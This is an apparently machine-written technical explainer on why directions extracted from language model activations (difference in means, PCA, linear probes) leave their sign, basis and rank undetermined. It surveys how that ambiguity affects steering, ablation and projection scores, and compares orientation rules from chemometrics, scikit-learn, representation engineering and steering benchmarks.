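# Sign, basis and rank ambiguity in directions extracted from language models

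## What an extracted direction is and what the data leave undetermined

A large language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, the model produces a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token position. An activation has several hundred entries in small models and many thousands in large ones. Each activation is a vector, or a point in a space with that many dimensions. Researchers ask whether a property of the text, such as its sentiment or truth, corresponds to position along one line through that space. When it seems to, they summarise the property as a direction, a vector of length one usually written v.

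Steering means adding a multiple of v to the activations while the model runs. Ablation means deleting the part of each activation that lies along v. A projection score is the dot product of an activation with v, used to measure, for instance, how positive a sentence is. These uses are now routine. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for controlling models through their internals, still uses the standard ways of extracting a direction as its baselines. *Who Moved My Z Boson?* (2026), which applies steering to a generator of particle-physics events, describes the simplest of these extraction methods as the most common in language models.

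An extraction method returns a definite list of numbers, but the data often determine only part of the result. They may leave open whether the answer is v or −v (sign ambiguity). They may determine a plane or larger subspace but not the axes inside it (basis or rotation ambiguity). When a method returns many axes in order of importance, researchers must choose how many to keep (rank ambiguity). How much these ambiguities matter depends on how the direction is used. Steering with the wrong sign pushes the model away from the intended behaviour, while ablation gives the same result with either sign.

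### Three common extractors

All the usual methods start from examples that differ in the target concept. The cleanest examples are contrast pairs, two inputs that differ in the concept and ideally in nothing else. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) uses pairs that share a multiple-choice question but end in different answer letters, one for the behaviour of interest and one for its opposite. Running the model on both inputs gives a positive activation h⁺ and a negative activation h⁻.

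The difference in means is the average positive activation minus the average negative one, μ⁺ − μ⁻, commonly rescaled to length one. Its sign depends on the order of subtraction, so swapping the labels reverses the direction. The method also works with more than two classes. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) took 7,417 texts, each labeled with one of eight emotions, and averaged the activations of two small Qwen models for each emotion. They then subtracted the mean of the other seven averages from each one. Each resulting vector points from the other emotions toward the named one.

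Im and Li prove that the difference in means is the best single shift v for carrying each negative activation h⁻ to its positive partner h⁺, when error is measured as the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². That average is the spread of the pairwise differences, which doesn't depend on v, plus the squared distance from v to their mean, which is zero when v is the mean. In tests on seven behaviours with a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the difference in means also steered multiple-choice answers better than all the other methods tested. For corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), it reached 90 per cent accuracy, against 82 for a probe and 68 and 62 for two variants of principal component analysis.

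However, the theorem is about distances between activations, and the sign that the labels fix may not be the one that produces the behaviour. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) documents vectors, in three models and across five concepts, that detect a concept with one sign and steer toward it with the opposite sign.

Ghojogh and Crowley (2019), in *Unsupervised and Supervised Principal Component Analysis*, formulate principal component analysis (PCA) as an optimisation problem. After the mean is subtracted from the data, PCA finds the unit vector u along which the projected data vary most, which is the u that maximises uᵀSu, where S is the covariance matrix. The solution satisfies Su = λu, so u is an eigenvector of S, and its eigenvalue λ measures the variance along it. Replacing u with −u leaves uᵀSu unchanged and still satisfies the eigenvector equation, so PCA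 does not determine the sign of u. *EasySteer* (2025), the paper behind a steering software package, accordingly describes principal components as "undirected" and adds a separate step to orient them.

The singular value decomposition (SVD) is closely related to principal component analysis. It factors any matrix A, such as one with an activation in each row, as A = UDVᵀ. The columns of U and of V are orthogonal unit vectors, and D is a diagonal matrix whose non-negative entries are called singular values. If the analyst first subtracts the mean activation from each row, the columns of V are the principal components. Otherwise, the first column of V may mostly reflect the mean of the activations rather than how they vary.

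Papers that list PCA among their methods apply it to different matrices. *AxBench* (2025), a steering benchmark, takes the first principal component of the positive examples alone, while *SteeringSafety* (2025), another benchmark, pools both classes. A variant called linear artificial tomography (LAT) applies PCA to differences between activations. *SteeringSafety* forms those differences from random pairs regardless of label, so the order of subtraction is unrelated to the concept. The choice of matrix can also determine whether a first principal component exists. Im and Li point out that if every positive activation were displaced from its negative partner by exactly the same vector, the paired differences would have no variance and so no first principal component, although the difference in means would recover the displacement perfectly.

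A linear probe is a classifier whose weight vector is used as the direction. In logistic regression, the analyst fits weights w and an offset b so that σ(w·h + b) estimates the probability that h came from a positive example, where σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The weight vector is perpendicular to the boundary between the predicted classes, and its sign depends on how the labels are coded. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) codes a prompt as 1 if it contains the concept and 0 if it does not, so w points toward the concept. If the coding were reversed, the same fit would return −w, because σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

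On clean data these methods can nearly agree. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used several of them to extract a sentiment direction from templated film reviews in the first layer of GPT2-small. They compared the results by cosine, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposites. The difference in means had a cosine of 0.99 with the logistic-regression weights and 0.95 with the first principal component. In contrast, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.54 between a mean-difference vector and a principal component for sentiment. The minus sign is uninformative unless someone has chosen which way the component points.

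### Why a probe's weights can lean away from the difference in means

A probe's weights are the ones that best separate two classes, and the best separating direction need not be the displacement between them. In linear discriminant analysis, the classical method, the weights are

w ∝ C⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻),

where C is the covariance of the activations within each class. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that logistic regression finds this same direction given unlimited data and classes with equal covariance. With real samples and regularisation the formula is only a rough guide, but it explains where the tilt comes from.

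Suppose activations have two coordinates and the class means differ by (1, 0), so only the first coordinate carries the concept. Suppose also that within each class, both coordinates have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.8. The probe direction C⁻¹(1, 0) is then proportional to (1, −0.8). The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but it gets a large negative weight because its noise is correlated with the noise in the first, and subtracting it cancels some of that noise. The probe direction lies about 39 degrees from the difference in means. It classifies better than the difference in means, but steering with it also lowers the second coordinate, which does not carry the concept.

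Let δ be the difference in means. Its dot product with the discriminant weights is proportional to δᵀC⁻¹δ, which is positive whenever the covariance matrix C is invertible. The two vectors are therefore less than 90 degrees apart when their labels match, although individual coordinates can have opposite signs.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, measured the effect in image classifiers. They planted artificial concepts in pictures, such as a timestamp or extra brightness, so they could compare each estimate with the true shift in the activations. Classifier weights better separated images with the concept from those without it, but a pattern estimate, which for binary labels reduces to the difference in means, was closer to the true shift in every layer and dataset they tried. Neuroscientists who decode brain recordings correct for the same tilt by multiplying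 the weights by the data covariance, which undoes the inverse in the formula. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* makes this correction and then reports only magnitudes, because the signs can still depend on arbitrary choices such as class labels.

Steering experiments on language models give similar but less consistent evidence. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on true and false statements about cities, then added each probe's direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for a model that affirmed the false statements as confidently as true ones. In the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, the difference in means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two classified the vocabulary statements about equally well. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the scores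 were 0.58 and 0.55, and logistic regression did better at making true statements look false. Classification accuracy therefore predicted causal effect poorly in the smaller model, but the results from the larger one give no reason to think that probe weights always steer badly.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports a test on 36 datasets in which adding the difference in means to the negative activations brought them into line with the positive ones along the classifier's direction as well. The averages must match because a shift by μ⁺ − μ⁻ makes the two class means equal, so their projections onto any direction are also equal.

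### Sign, rotation and rank

The SVD of a matrix, UDVᵀ, is a sum of terms dᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ, one for each singular value. Negating both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves the term unchanged, because (−uᵢ)(−vᵢ)ᵀ = uᵢvᵢᵀ, so the signs of the vectors are ambiguous. Negating only one of them would reverse the term's sign and give the wrong matrix. Each pair can flip independently, so n components have 2ⁿ valid sign patterns. *Denoising Functional Maps* (2025), a paper on matching three-dimensional shapes, gives the same count for eigenvectors.

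Zhang (2015), in *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond*, proves that if all the non-zero singular values differ, the singular vectors are unique except that each left vector and its matching right vector can flip sign together. Zhang also proves that if several are equal, any rotation or reflection can be applied to the vectors that share the value, provided the same one is applied to the left and right vectors. The smallest example is the two-by-two identity matrix I, whose singular values are both 1. Since I = R I Rᵀ for every rotation R, any pair of perpendicular axes in the plane is a correct set of singular vectors.

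*σ-PCA* (Kanavati, Katsnith and Tsuneki, 2023) contrasts pictures of an ellipse and a circle. The ellipse's shape determines its long axis, but not which end of that axis is the front. A circle has no long axis, so variance gives no reason to choose one diameter over another.

Software returns an axis even when the data don't determine one. *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (2022) reports that the Python libraries numpy and scipy, under default settings, tend to return eigenvectors that differ in sign or basis for the same symmetric matrix, although each library gives the same result on every call. Other solvers use random numbers, so their results vary from call to call. Kanavati and colleagues add that eigenvalues computed from real data are never exactly equal, so a solver may reproduce the same rotation every time. Getting the same vector on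 a rerun therefore doesn't show whether the data determined the axis.

Rank depends partly on arithmetic and partly on the researchers' choices. The eight emotion vectors of Khan and colleagues add up to zero, because each emotion's average enters the sum once with weight 1 and seven times with weight −1/7, so they span at most seven dimensions whatever the data. To filter out patterns common to emotionally neutral text, the researchers also ran PCA on 12,810 neutral examples and removed the smallest number of components that together explained at least 50 per cent of the variance. A threshold of 40 or 60 per cent would have been just as legitimate and could have left different emotion vectors.

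The ambiguities also compound. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes a steering vector built from the top k principal directions, each weighted by the share of variance it explains, and repeats the evaluation for several values of k. The method must align the components' signs before adding them. Suppose two perpendicular components have weights 0.7 and 0.3. Flipping the second changes the sum from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.7, −0.3), which points about 46 degrees away from the original. Reversing the sign of the whole sum cannot correct this error, although it would correct a sign error in a single component.

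### Why nearly equal variances are almost as bad as equal ones

Exact ties between eigenvalues are rare in measured data, but near-ties also leave the eigenvectors poorly determined. For example, if a covariance matrix has variances of 1.01 and 0.99 along two perpendicular axes and no covariance between them, the leading component is the first axis. If a fresh sample of prompts adds a covariance of 0.05, the leading component rotates by about 39 degrees. With variances of 3 and 1, the same change would rotate it by less than 1.5 degrees.

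The general statement is the Davis–Kahan theorem of 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, put it in a form that needs only the eigenvalues of the true covariance matrix S. Let Ŝ be the matrix that the analyst estimates from a sample, and θ the angle between the true j-th eigenvector and its estimate. Then

sin θ ≤ 2‖Ŝ − S‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

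The numerator contains the perturbation, which is the most that the error matrix Ŝ − S can stretch a unit vector. The denominator is the eigengap, the distance from λⱼ to its nearer neighbour (for the leading component, only the gap below counts). With a perturbation of 0.2 and an eigengap of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.8, which allows an angle of up to about 53 degrees. With the same perturbation and an eigengap of 5, it is 0.08, which allows up to about 4.6 degrees. Once the eigengap falls to twice the perturbation, the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out any angle.

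The actual error can be smaller than the bound. In a two-dimensional example from Yu and colleagues, the true sine is exactly half the bound. They also bound the distance between the estimated and true eigenvectors, rather than the angle between their lines, but this version requires the estimate to have a non-negative dot product with the true eigenvector. Without that condition, a perfect estimate with the opposite sign would count as an error of length 2.

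A subspace can be stable when the axes inside it are not. Principal angles measure how far apart two subspaces are, whatever basis is used to describe each one. *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) restates a bound on these angles for the leading d components. The sine of the largest angle is at most twice the perturbation divided by λ_d − λ_{d+1}, the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. The bound does not depend on the gaps among the retained eigenvalues. Suppose the eigenvalues are 10, 9.9 and 3, and the perturbation is 0.2. For the first component alone, the bound is 0.4/0.1 = 4, which is useless because a sine cannot exceed 1. For the plane of the first two, the bound is 0.4/6.9, which limits the angle to about 3.3 degrees. An analyst with these data can therefore know the plane well and have almost no idea where the first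 component points within it. Keeping only the first component would also be a bad choice of rank, since it would discard one of two components that the sample cannot reliably tell apart.

### What each intervention depends on

Steering replaces an activation h with h + av, where the number a sets the strength. If the direction v has the wrong sign, the result is h − av, which moves the activation the same distance in the opposite direction. For example, if h = (1, 1) and v is the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), adding 2v gives (2.2, 2.6) and adding −2v gives (−0.2, −0.6). Researchers often scale the strength to the size of the activation. Khan and colleagues moved each token's activation by 1, 2.5 or 5 per cent of its length, and ran every test with both signs.

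Reversing a steering direction exactly reverses the displacement, but it may not reverse the effect on the model's behaviour, because the later layers are non-linear. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) examines small amounts of steering that happened to raise a Gemma model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. When the researchers reversed the directions, some of those gains disappeared and others turned into losses.

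Projection scores also change sign, since (−v)·h = −(v·h). In the example, the score is 1.4 for v and −1.4 for −v. A flip is easy to notice in a single score but harder in a series of scores from a direction recomputed as new data arrive. *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* (2019) describes regression coefficients on such components that change sign from one refit to the next while their size stays the same, which makes the series impossible to interpret.

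Ablation removes the component of h along v:

h′ = h − v(v·h).

Ablating a unit direction v from an activation x gives x − (x · v)v. Because v appears twice, reversing its sign doesn't change the result. For x = (1, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the result is (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12) with either sign. Tigges and colleagues found that ablating the sentiment direction removed 76 per cent of a model's above-chance accuracy on a film-review test, and the sign of their direction could not have affected that figure. A successful ablation is therefore no evidence that a direction has the right sign for steering.

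Ablating a whole subspace replaces the activation h with h − QQᵀh, where the columns of Q form an orthonormal basis for the subspace. Khan and colleagues multiply QQᵀh by a fraction β to remove only part of the component. Rotating the basis replaces Q with QR for some rotation R, which leaves the ablation unchanged because (QR)(QR)ᵀ = QRRᵀQᵀ = QQᵀ. Flipping the signs of basis vectors also has no effect. The ablation therefore depends only on the subspace, including its rank. Each extra column removes more of the activation, but Khan and colleagues note that subspaces of equal rank can change activations by different amounts. In their main comparison with random subspaces, they therefore matched the size of the change as well as the rank.

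When an analyst ablates a single axis of a subspace, the result depends on which basis the solver returned. Suppose h = (1, 1, 5) and the data have identified the plane of the first two coordinates but not the axes within it. Ablating the whole plane gives (0, 0, 5) in every basis. Ablating only the "first component" gives (0, 1, 5) if the solver returned (1, 0, 0), gives (0, 0, 5) if it returned (1, 1, 0)/√2, and leaves h unchanged if it returned (1, −1, 0)/√2. Steering along one axis of the plane, or reading a score from it, depends on the basis in the same way.

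One-sided operations depend on sign even when they only remove part of an activation. A cap, for example, lowers the projection score to a limit c when the score exceeds c and otherwise does nothing. With c = 1, the activation (1, 1) has a score of 1.4 along v, so the cap subtracts 0.4v and gives (0.76, 0.68). Along −v the score is −1.4, which is below the limit, so the cap leaves the activation unchanged. Similarly, a detector that flags scores above a positive threshold will, if the sign is wrong, miss the cases it should catch and flag their opposites.

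| Operation | Replace v by −v | Rotate the basis within the subspace | Keep more or fewer components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering, h + av | Displacement reverses | Changes the result if v is one axis of the subspace | Changes the result if v combines several components |
| Projection score, v·h | Score changes sign | Changes the score on each axis | Adds or drops scores and leaves the others alone |
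| Ablation of one direction | No effect | Changes the result if v is one axis of the subspace | No effect while v stays the same |
| Ablation of a whole subspace | No effect | No effect | Changes how much the operation removes |
| Threshold or cap on a score | Acts on the opposite inputs | Changes which inputs it acts on | No effect while v stays the same |

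## Rules for choosing the sign, from chemometrics to representation engineering

Because neither PCA nor the SVD fixes a sign, researchers add an orientation rule to choose between a direction and its negative. Some rules use only the numbers in the vector, while others compare the vector with the data, with labels or with the behaviour of the steered model. Different rules can choose opposite signs.

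### Pointing a vector the way its data point

Researchers in chemometrics, the statistical analysis of chemical measurements, encountered this problem well before anyone steered a language model. In *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007) trace the sign of a singular vector to steps that solvers take for numerical stability, which have nothing to do with the data. On one small matrix, MATLAB's two SVD routines returned opposite signs for three of the four left singular vectors. In a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries, every number was positive, but every entry of the first right singular vector was negative, so the vector pointed away from all the data it summarised.

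Bro and colleagues, who published the work in the *Journal of Chemometrics* in 2008, proposed that a singular vector should point the same way as most of the data it represents, with large values counting for more. For a data matrix X and its k-th pair of singular vectors, u and v, their algorithm has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of u with each column x of X, square it, and put its original sign back. The sum over the columns is s_left = Σ sign(u·x)(u·x)².
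2. Do the same with v and the rows of X to get s_right.
3. If both sums are positive, keep the pair, and if both are negative, flip both vectors. If the sums disagree, follow the one with the larger absolute value.

The full algorithm also subtracts the other components from X before the first two steps. That makes no difference in an ordinary SVD, whose components are orthogonal, but it helps in related methods whose components are correlated.

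For an ordinary SVD, the rule in effect compares the weight of each vector's positive entries with that of its negative entries. The dot product of u with the j-th column of X equals the singular value d times the j-th entry of v. The first sum is therefore d² times the difference between the sum of v's squared positive entries and the sum of its squared negative entries. The second sum is the same expression with u in place of v.

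Bro and colleagues tested the rule on eigenfaces, which are the main patterns of variation in a set of face photographs and can be displayed as pictures. They had 265 photographs of ten people and drew 200 at random for each run. Between runs, MATLAB's standard routine turned the second eigenface, and occasionally the third, into its photographic negative. With the rule, the first three eigenfaces all kept the same sign.

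Their other test used 61 fluorescence spectra with 201 measurements each. They resampled the spectra 100 times and recomputed the first three components to see how uncertain each one was. Without the rule, copies of the same component appeared with both signs, so their spread didn't reflect the component's uncertainty. Applying the rule made the copies directly comparable.

The rule fails when the sums are close to zero, and centring the data, as PCA does, makes this more likely. The projections of centred data onto a component add up to zero, so their signed squares can have a nonzero sum only if the projections are distributed asymmetrically around zero. Projections of −1, −1 and 2 give −1 − 1 + 4 = 2, which clearly determines the sign, but −1, 0 and 1 give 0. Using both the rows and the columns helps when only one of them gives a sum near zero.

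If an analyst pools activations from honest and dishonest statements, the rule orients the component toward the heavier side of the data, which is not necessarily the honest side.

### Conventions that make output reproducible

Numerical software often uses a simpler convention, which makes the entry with the largest absolute value in each vector positive. The `svd_flip` function in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, applies this rule to the left singular vectors by default and to the right ones as an option. Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer, who borrowed the function for another library, say its purpose is to make the output deterministic. Dask's `svd_flip` likewise aims to make results match across solvers and random seeds, and its documentation calls the side on which the vectors end up "shared but arbitrary".

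Bro and colleagues objected that this convention doesn't help interpretation. It can also give inconsistent signs when the data change slightly. Suppose one sample gives the vector (0.71, −0.70) and the next gives (0.70, −0.71), less than one degree away. The convention keeps the first, because its entry with the largest absolute value is already positive, but flips the second to (−0.70, 0.71), so the two vectors now point in nearly opposite directions.

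The signs also depend on whether the rule uses the left or right singular vectors. Before version 1.5, scikit-learn set the signs of principal components from the projections of the examples onto each component. Version 1.5 began using the entries of the components themselves, so that every solver, including a new one that works from the covariance matrix, would give the same signs.

Such a change can reverse a vector, as it does for a matrix in rwig's *Truncated SVD*, the documentation of an R package that implements both this convention and Bro's rule. The matrix has rows (1, 3) and (2, −4), and its first right singular vector is (0.23, −0.97) or the negative of that. The rows' projections onto (0.23, −0.97) are −2.69 and 4.35. The projection with the larger absolute value is positive, so a convention based on projections keeps this vector. The entry with the larger absolute value is negative,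 so a convention based on entries returns (−0.23, 0.97). An analyst who saved a steering coefficient under one convention and recomputed the vector under the other would steer in the opposite direction from the one intended.

Bro's rule gives (−0.23, 0.97) for this matrix. Starting from (0.23, −0.97), the sum over rows is −7.2 + 18.9 = 11.7, which favours keeping the sign, but the sum over columns is −23.4, which favours flipping it and is larger in magnitude. An answer in the MathWorks MATLAB forum thread *How does the svd function determine or fix the phase* recommends that users who need the sign to stay the same over time apply their own standard to the output.

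Jay Damask's algorithm in *A Consistently Oriented Basis for Eigenanalysis* is meant for eigenvectors that an analyst recomputes as new data arrive. It sorts the eigenvectors by eigenvalue and flips the first if its dot product with the first coordinate axis is negative. It then rotates the whole set so that this eigenvector lies on the axis, and repeats the flip test and rotation for the second eigenvector and the second axis within the remaining dimensions.

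For example, take the eigenvectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first has a positive dot product with the first axis, so it keeps its sign. The rotation that carries it to (1, 0) carries the second to (0, −1), which points opposite to the second axis. The algorithm therefore flips the second eigenvector to (−0.8, 0.6).

The procedure prevents many arbitrary flips, but it is poorly suited to activations. The sign of the leading eigenvector depends only on its first coordinate. In a unit vector with 4,096 entries, a typical entry is about 1/64, so a small change in the data can reverse the sign of that coordinate and make the procedure flip the whole vector. Damask also distinguishes a consistent orientation from a correct one. The analyst has to use outside knowledge of the context to decide whether a positive score on a component should mean more or less of some outcome.

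### The reading vector

In representation engineering, the outside knowledge used to choose the sign usually comes from labels. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for methods that read and control a model through its activations. Its main extraction method, LAT, produces a direction called a reading vector.

The researchers start with a prompt template. To study truthfulness, for instance, they give the model a question and an answer, ask it to consider how truthful the answer is, and end the prompt just before the model would state the amount of truthfulness. They record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they tell the model to pretend to be an honest person in one prompt and a dishonest person in the other, follow both instructions with the same text, and record activations throughout the response.

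They then pair the activations, subtract one member of each pair from the other, rescale the differences to length one and run PCA on them. The first principal component is the reading vector. Typically 5 to 128 pairs are enough. They judge each new input by its projection score on this vector.

PCA subtracts the mean, so it finds no direction in differences that are all the same. For behaviours, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse every second difference, so that identical differences δ alternate between δ and −δ. Their mean is then zero, and the first component lies along δ. For concepts, shuffling the members of each pair has a similar effect, and they found that it increased the variance captured by the components. But differences that point equally in both directions contain no information about which end is honest.

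On question-answering benchmarks, Zou and colleagues extracted directions without labels, then used labels only to choose the layer and the sign. In their appendix, they write the sign correction as v′ = v × sign(s) for a stimulus s, which could be read as giving each input its own sign.

The rule is clearer in the code. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024) adapts the reader from the released repository and computes one sign for each component at each layer. It takes groups of examples in which one item has the positive label, such as the correct answer to a question, and counts how often that item has the highest projection in its group and how often it has the lowest. The sign is +1 if the highest is more common and −1 if the lowest is.

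With two items in each group, this is a majority vote. With more, the labelled item, such as a correct answer, can rank in the middle in most groups, and the sign then depends only on the groups where it ranks highest or lowest. If it ranks highest in 40 per cent of groups and lowest in 30 per cent, the code returns +1. The code also returns +1 in a tie, which leaves the solver's arbitrary sign in place.

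The code also stores the signs separately from the directions. Its scoring function projects activations onto the raw component without applying the sign, so the calling program must multiply the result by the sign. A program with no orientation step can return inverted vectors at random, as one in llama.cpp did.

A majority vote over a few labelled pairs can choose the wrong sign. If each pair independently has a 70 per cent chance of indicating the correct sign, the majority is correct about 84 per cent of the time with five pairs and 98 per cent with 25. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Zou and colleagues chose the sign and layer with 25 labelled examples in one setting and five in another.

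Their results suggest that the sign was stable even with five. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model scored 69.8 per cent in that setting, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points over 15 trials. Choosing the answer with the highest probability under the same model scored 29.9 per cent. A reversed reading vector would choose the answer that looked least truthful, so even occasional reversals should have produced a much larger spread.

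### Comparing averages and counting pairs

Later steering packages also use labels but summarise them differently. In EasySteer, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) compute the average projection onto the component for the positive and negative examples separately, and flip the component if the positive average is lower. The gap between the two averages is v·(μ⁺ − μ⁻), so this mean rule ensures that the component never points against the difference in means.

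The rule is only as informative as that dot product, which depends on how PCA found the component. The first of EasySteer's two PCA variants subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both members, so every pair contributes half its difference and the negative of that half. The mean is then exactly zero, and PCA can find the displacement between the classes.

The second variant applies PCA to the positive-minus-negative differences. If the differences are (2, 1) and (2, −1), their mean is (2, 0). Standard PCA subtracts this mean and returns (0, 1) or (0, −1) as the first component. Both are perpendicular to the difference in means, so the positive and negative examples have the same average projection, and the rule keeps whichever sign the solver returned. With real data, the dot product of the component and the difference in means would rarely be exactly zero, but noise could determine its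 sign.

Components oriented in this way can steer well. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, PCA steering raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.6 to 62.7 per cent, while the difference in means raised it to 56.8. In a smaller Qwen model, the difference in means did slightly better than PCA. Xu and colleagues do not specify which variant of PCA produced these figures.

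The PCA method in *SteeringSafety* uses a majority rule instead. It pairs positive and negative examples in order, then flips the component's sign if the positive example has the lower projection in most pairs.

The two rules can disagree. Suppose five pairs have these projections onto a component v:

| Pair | Positive example | Negative example | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
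| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 6 | −6 |

The positive example is higher in four of the five pairs, so the majority rule keeps v. The positive average is 1.6 and the negative average is 2.0, so the mean rule returns −v. Applying Bro's signed squares to the differences gives 4 − 36 = −32, which also returns −v, by a wider margin. The majority rule ignores the size of each difference, the mean rule weights each difference in proportion to its size, and the signed squares give large differences even more weight.

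If the fifth pair's projection of 6 comes from a badly formatted prompt, the majority rule is better because that pair should not decide the sign. The mean rule is more sensible if the four small differences are noise and only the fifth pair strongly expresses the concept. In either case, the disagreement between the rules suggests that the component does not separate the classes reliably.

The majority rule also depends on how the examples are matched. If the same ten projections are re-paired so that the positive values 2, 1, 0, 3 and 2 are matched with the negative values 6, 2, 1, 1 and 0, in that order, the positive example is lower in three of five pairs and the majority rule flips v. The mean rule gives the same answer as before because the averages have not changed. The choice of matching matters more when the two classes contain unrelated prompts paired only by their order in the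 file than when each pair consists of a correct and an incorrect answer to one question, where it matters little.

The LAT variant in *SteeringSafety* has a larger problem, because its sign depends on the random order of the activations in each pair and is unrelated to the concept. It pairs activations without using their labels, then orients the component so that most of the differences have positive projections. Suppose v points toward honesty and each of five random pairs happens to contain one honest and one dishonest activation. If the honest activation comes first in four pairs, most differences point toward honesty and the rule keeps v, but if it comes first in only one, the rule returns −v. The pairs in the original LAT could also be unlabelled, but it used labels to set the sign afterwards.

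### Repairing the sign with a coefficient search

*SteeringSafety* has another step that can correct the sign. For methods that add a direction d to the activations, it tries every whole-number coefficient from −3 to 3 at a range of layers, discards combinations that change the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much, and keeps the remaining combination that scores best on validation examples.

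For a single direction, this repair is exact. Adding −d with coefficient −2 produces the same activation as adding d with coefficient 2. Because the range of coefficients is symmetric, the search can reach the same steered models, with the same validation scores, using either d or −d. A search over only positive coefficients would not have this property. The search sets the sign using the steered model's behaviour, while the mean and majority rules use the positions of labelled activations.

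*SteeringSafety* reports coefficients for three of its targets that show how often those two standards differ. Explicit bias is agreement with toxic statements about demographic groups. Extrinsic hallucinations are claims with no support in the prompt or the training data, and intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt. Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a difference in means taken from multiple-choice prompts.

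| Target | Model | CAA | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit bias | Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Explicit bias | Gemma-2-2B | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| Explicit bias | Llama-3.1-8B | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 | −2 | −3 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Gemma-2-2B | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Extrinsic hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Qwen-2.5-7B | −3 | −3 | −3 |
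| Intrinsic hallucination | Gemma-2-2B | −3 | −3 | 3 |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Llama-3.1-8B | −3 | 1 | 1 |

The negative examples for these targets contain incorrect answers, so a positive coefficient should push the model toward correct ones. But the search selected a negative coefficient in six of nine cases for CAA and five of nine for PCA, which both take their sign from labels. It selected a negative coefficient in four of nine cases for LAT, whose sign is unrelated to the labels. In this small sample, using labels to predict the useful sign worked no better than chance.

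Some of the negative coefficients probably reflect noise. Steering had almost no effect on extrinsic hallucination in the Gemma and Qwen models, so the coefficients tested in the search scored nearly the same. In the Llama model, CAA and PCA improved accuracy by roughly 50 per cent over the baseline, and both had positive coefficients.

Intrinsic hallucination in the Llama model is harder to explain this way. CAA reached a validation score of 0.488 with a coefficient of −3, almost the same as PCA's 0.493 with a coefficient of 1. The label-based sign of the CAA vector may have been wrong for steering in this case, as it was for the vectors in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*.

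The search is less effective when a method adds several directions at once, as the LAT variant does. This variant works cumulatively, so if the search selects layer 10 and the first candidate is layer 6, the variant adds a separate direction at layers 6, 8 and 10. Each direction has its own sign, but a single coefficient multiplies them all.

To see what follows, assume that the effects of the layers simply add up. Let gₗ be the effect of one unit of the correctly oriented direction at layer l, and let sₗ be +1 if the method found the right sign and −1 if it didn't. With coefficient α, the total effect is

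α(s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + … + sₙgₙ).

Suppose there are three layers and each has an effect of 1. If all three signs are right, a coefficient of 3 gives a total of 9. If all three are wrong, a coefficient of −3 also gives 9, which fully corrects the error. But if only the third is wrong, the highest total the search can find is 3 × (1 + 1 − 1) = 3, a third of the available effect. With two equally effective layers of opposite sign, the total is zero for every coefficient.

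The sign that the search selects can also be misleading. If the effects are 1, 1 and 3 and only the third direction is reversed, the sum in brackets is −1. The search then selects −3 and gets a total of 3 out of a possible 15, although two of the three directions already had the right sign.

How often the signs agree across layers depends on whether the method draws new random pairs at each layer. If it does, the signs are independent, and n layers all agree with probability 1/2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 in 4 for three layers and 1 in 64 for seven. If it reuses the same pairs, the signs will agree more often, because any excess of pairs with the positive example first is the same at every layer.

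Two results in *SteeringSafety* are consistent with a disagreement in sign between layers. For intrinsic hallucination in the Llama model, the search over LAT directions selected layer 10 with a coefficient of 1, which adds directions at layers 8 and 10. Without the limit on changes to ordinary predictions, the search selected layer 20 with a coefficient of −2, which adds directions at seven layers.

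The useful sign therefore reversed when more layers were included. This would happen if the later directions pointed the opposite way from the first two, but the reversal doesn't prove that they did, because stronger steering can also change a model's behaviour in non-linear ways. The validation score still rose from 0.433 to 0.647, close to the best PCA result, so any cancellation between directions did not stop the method from working.

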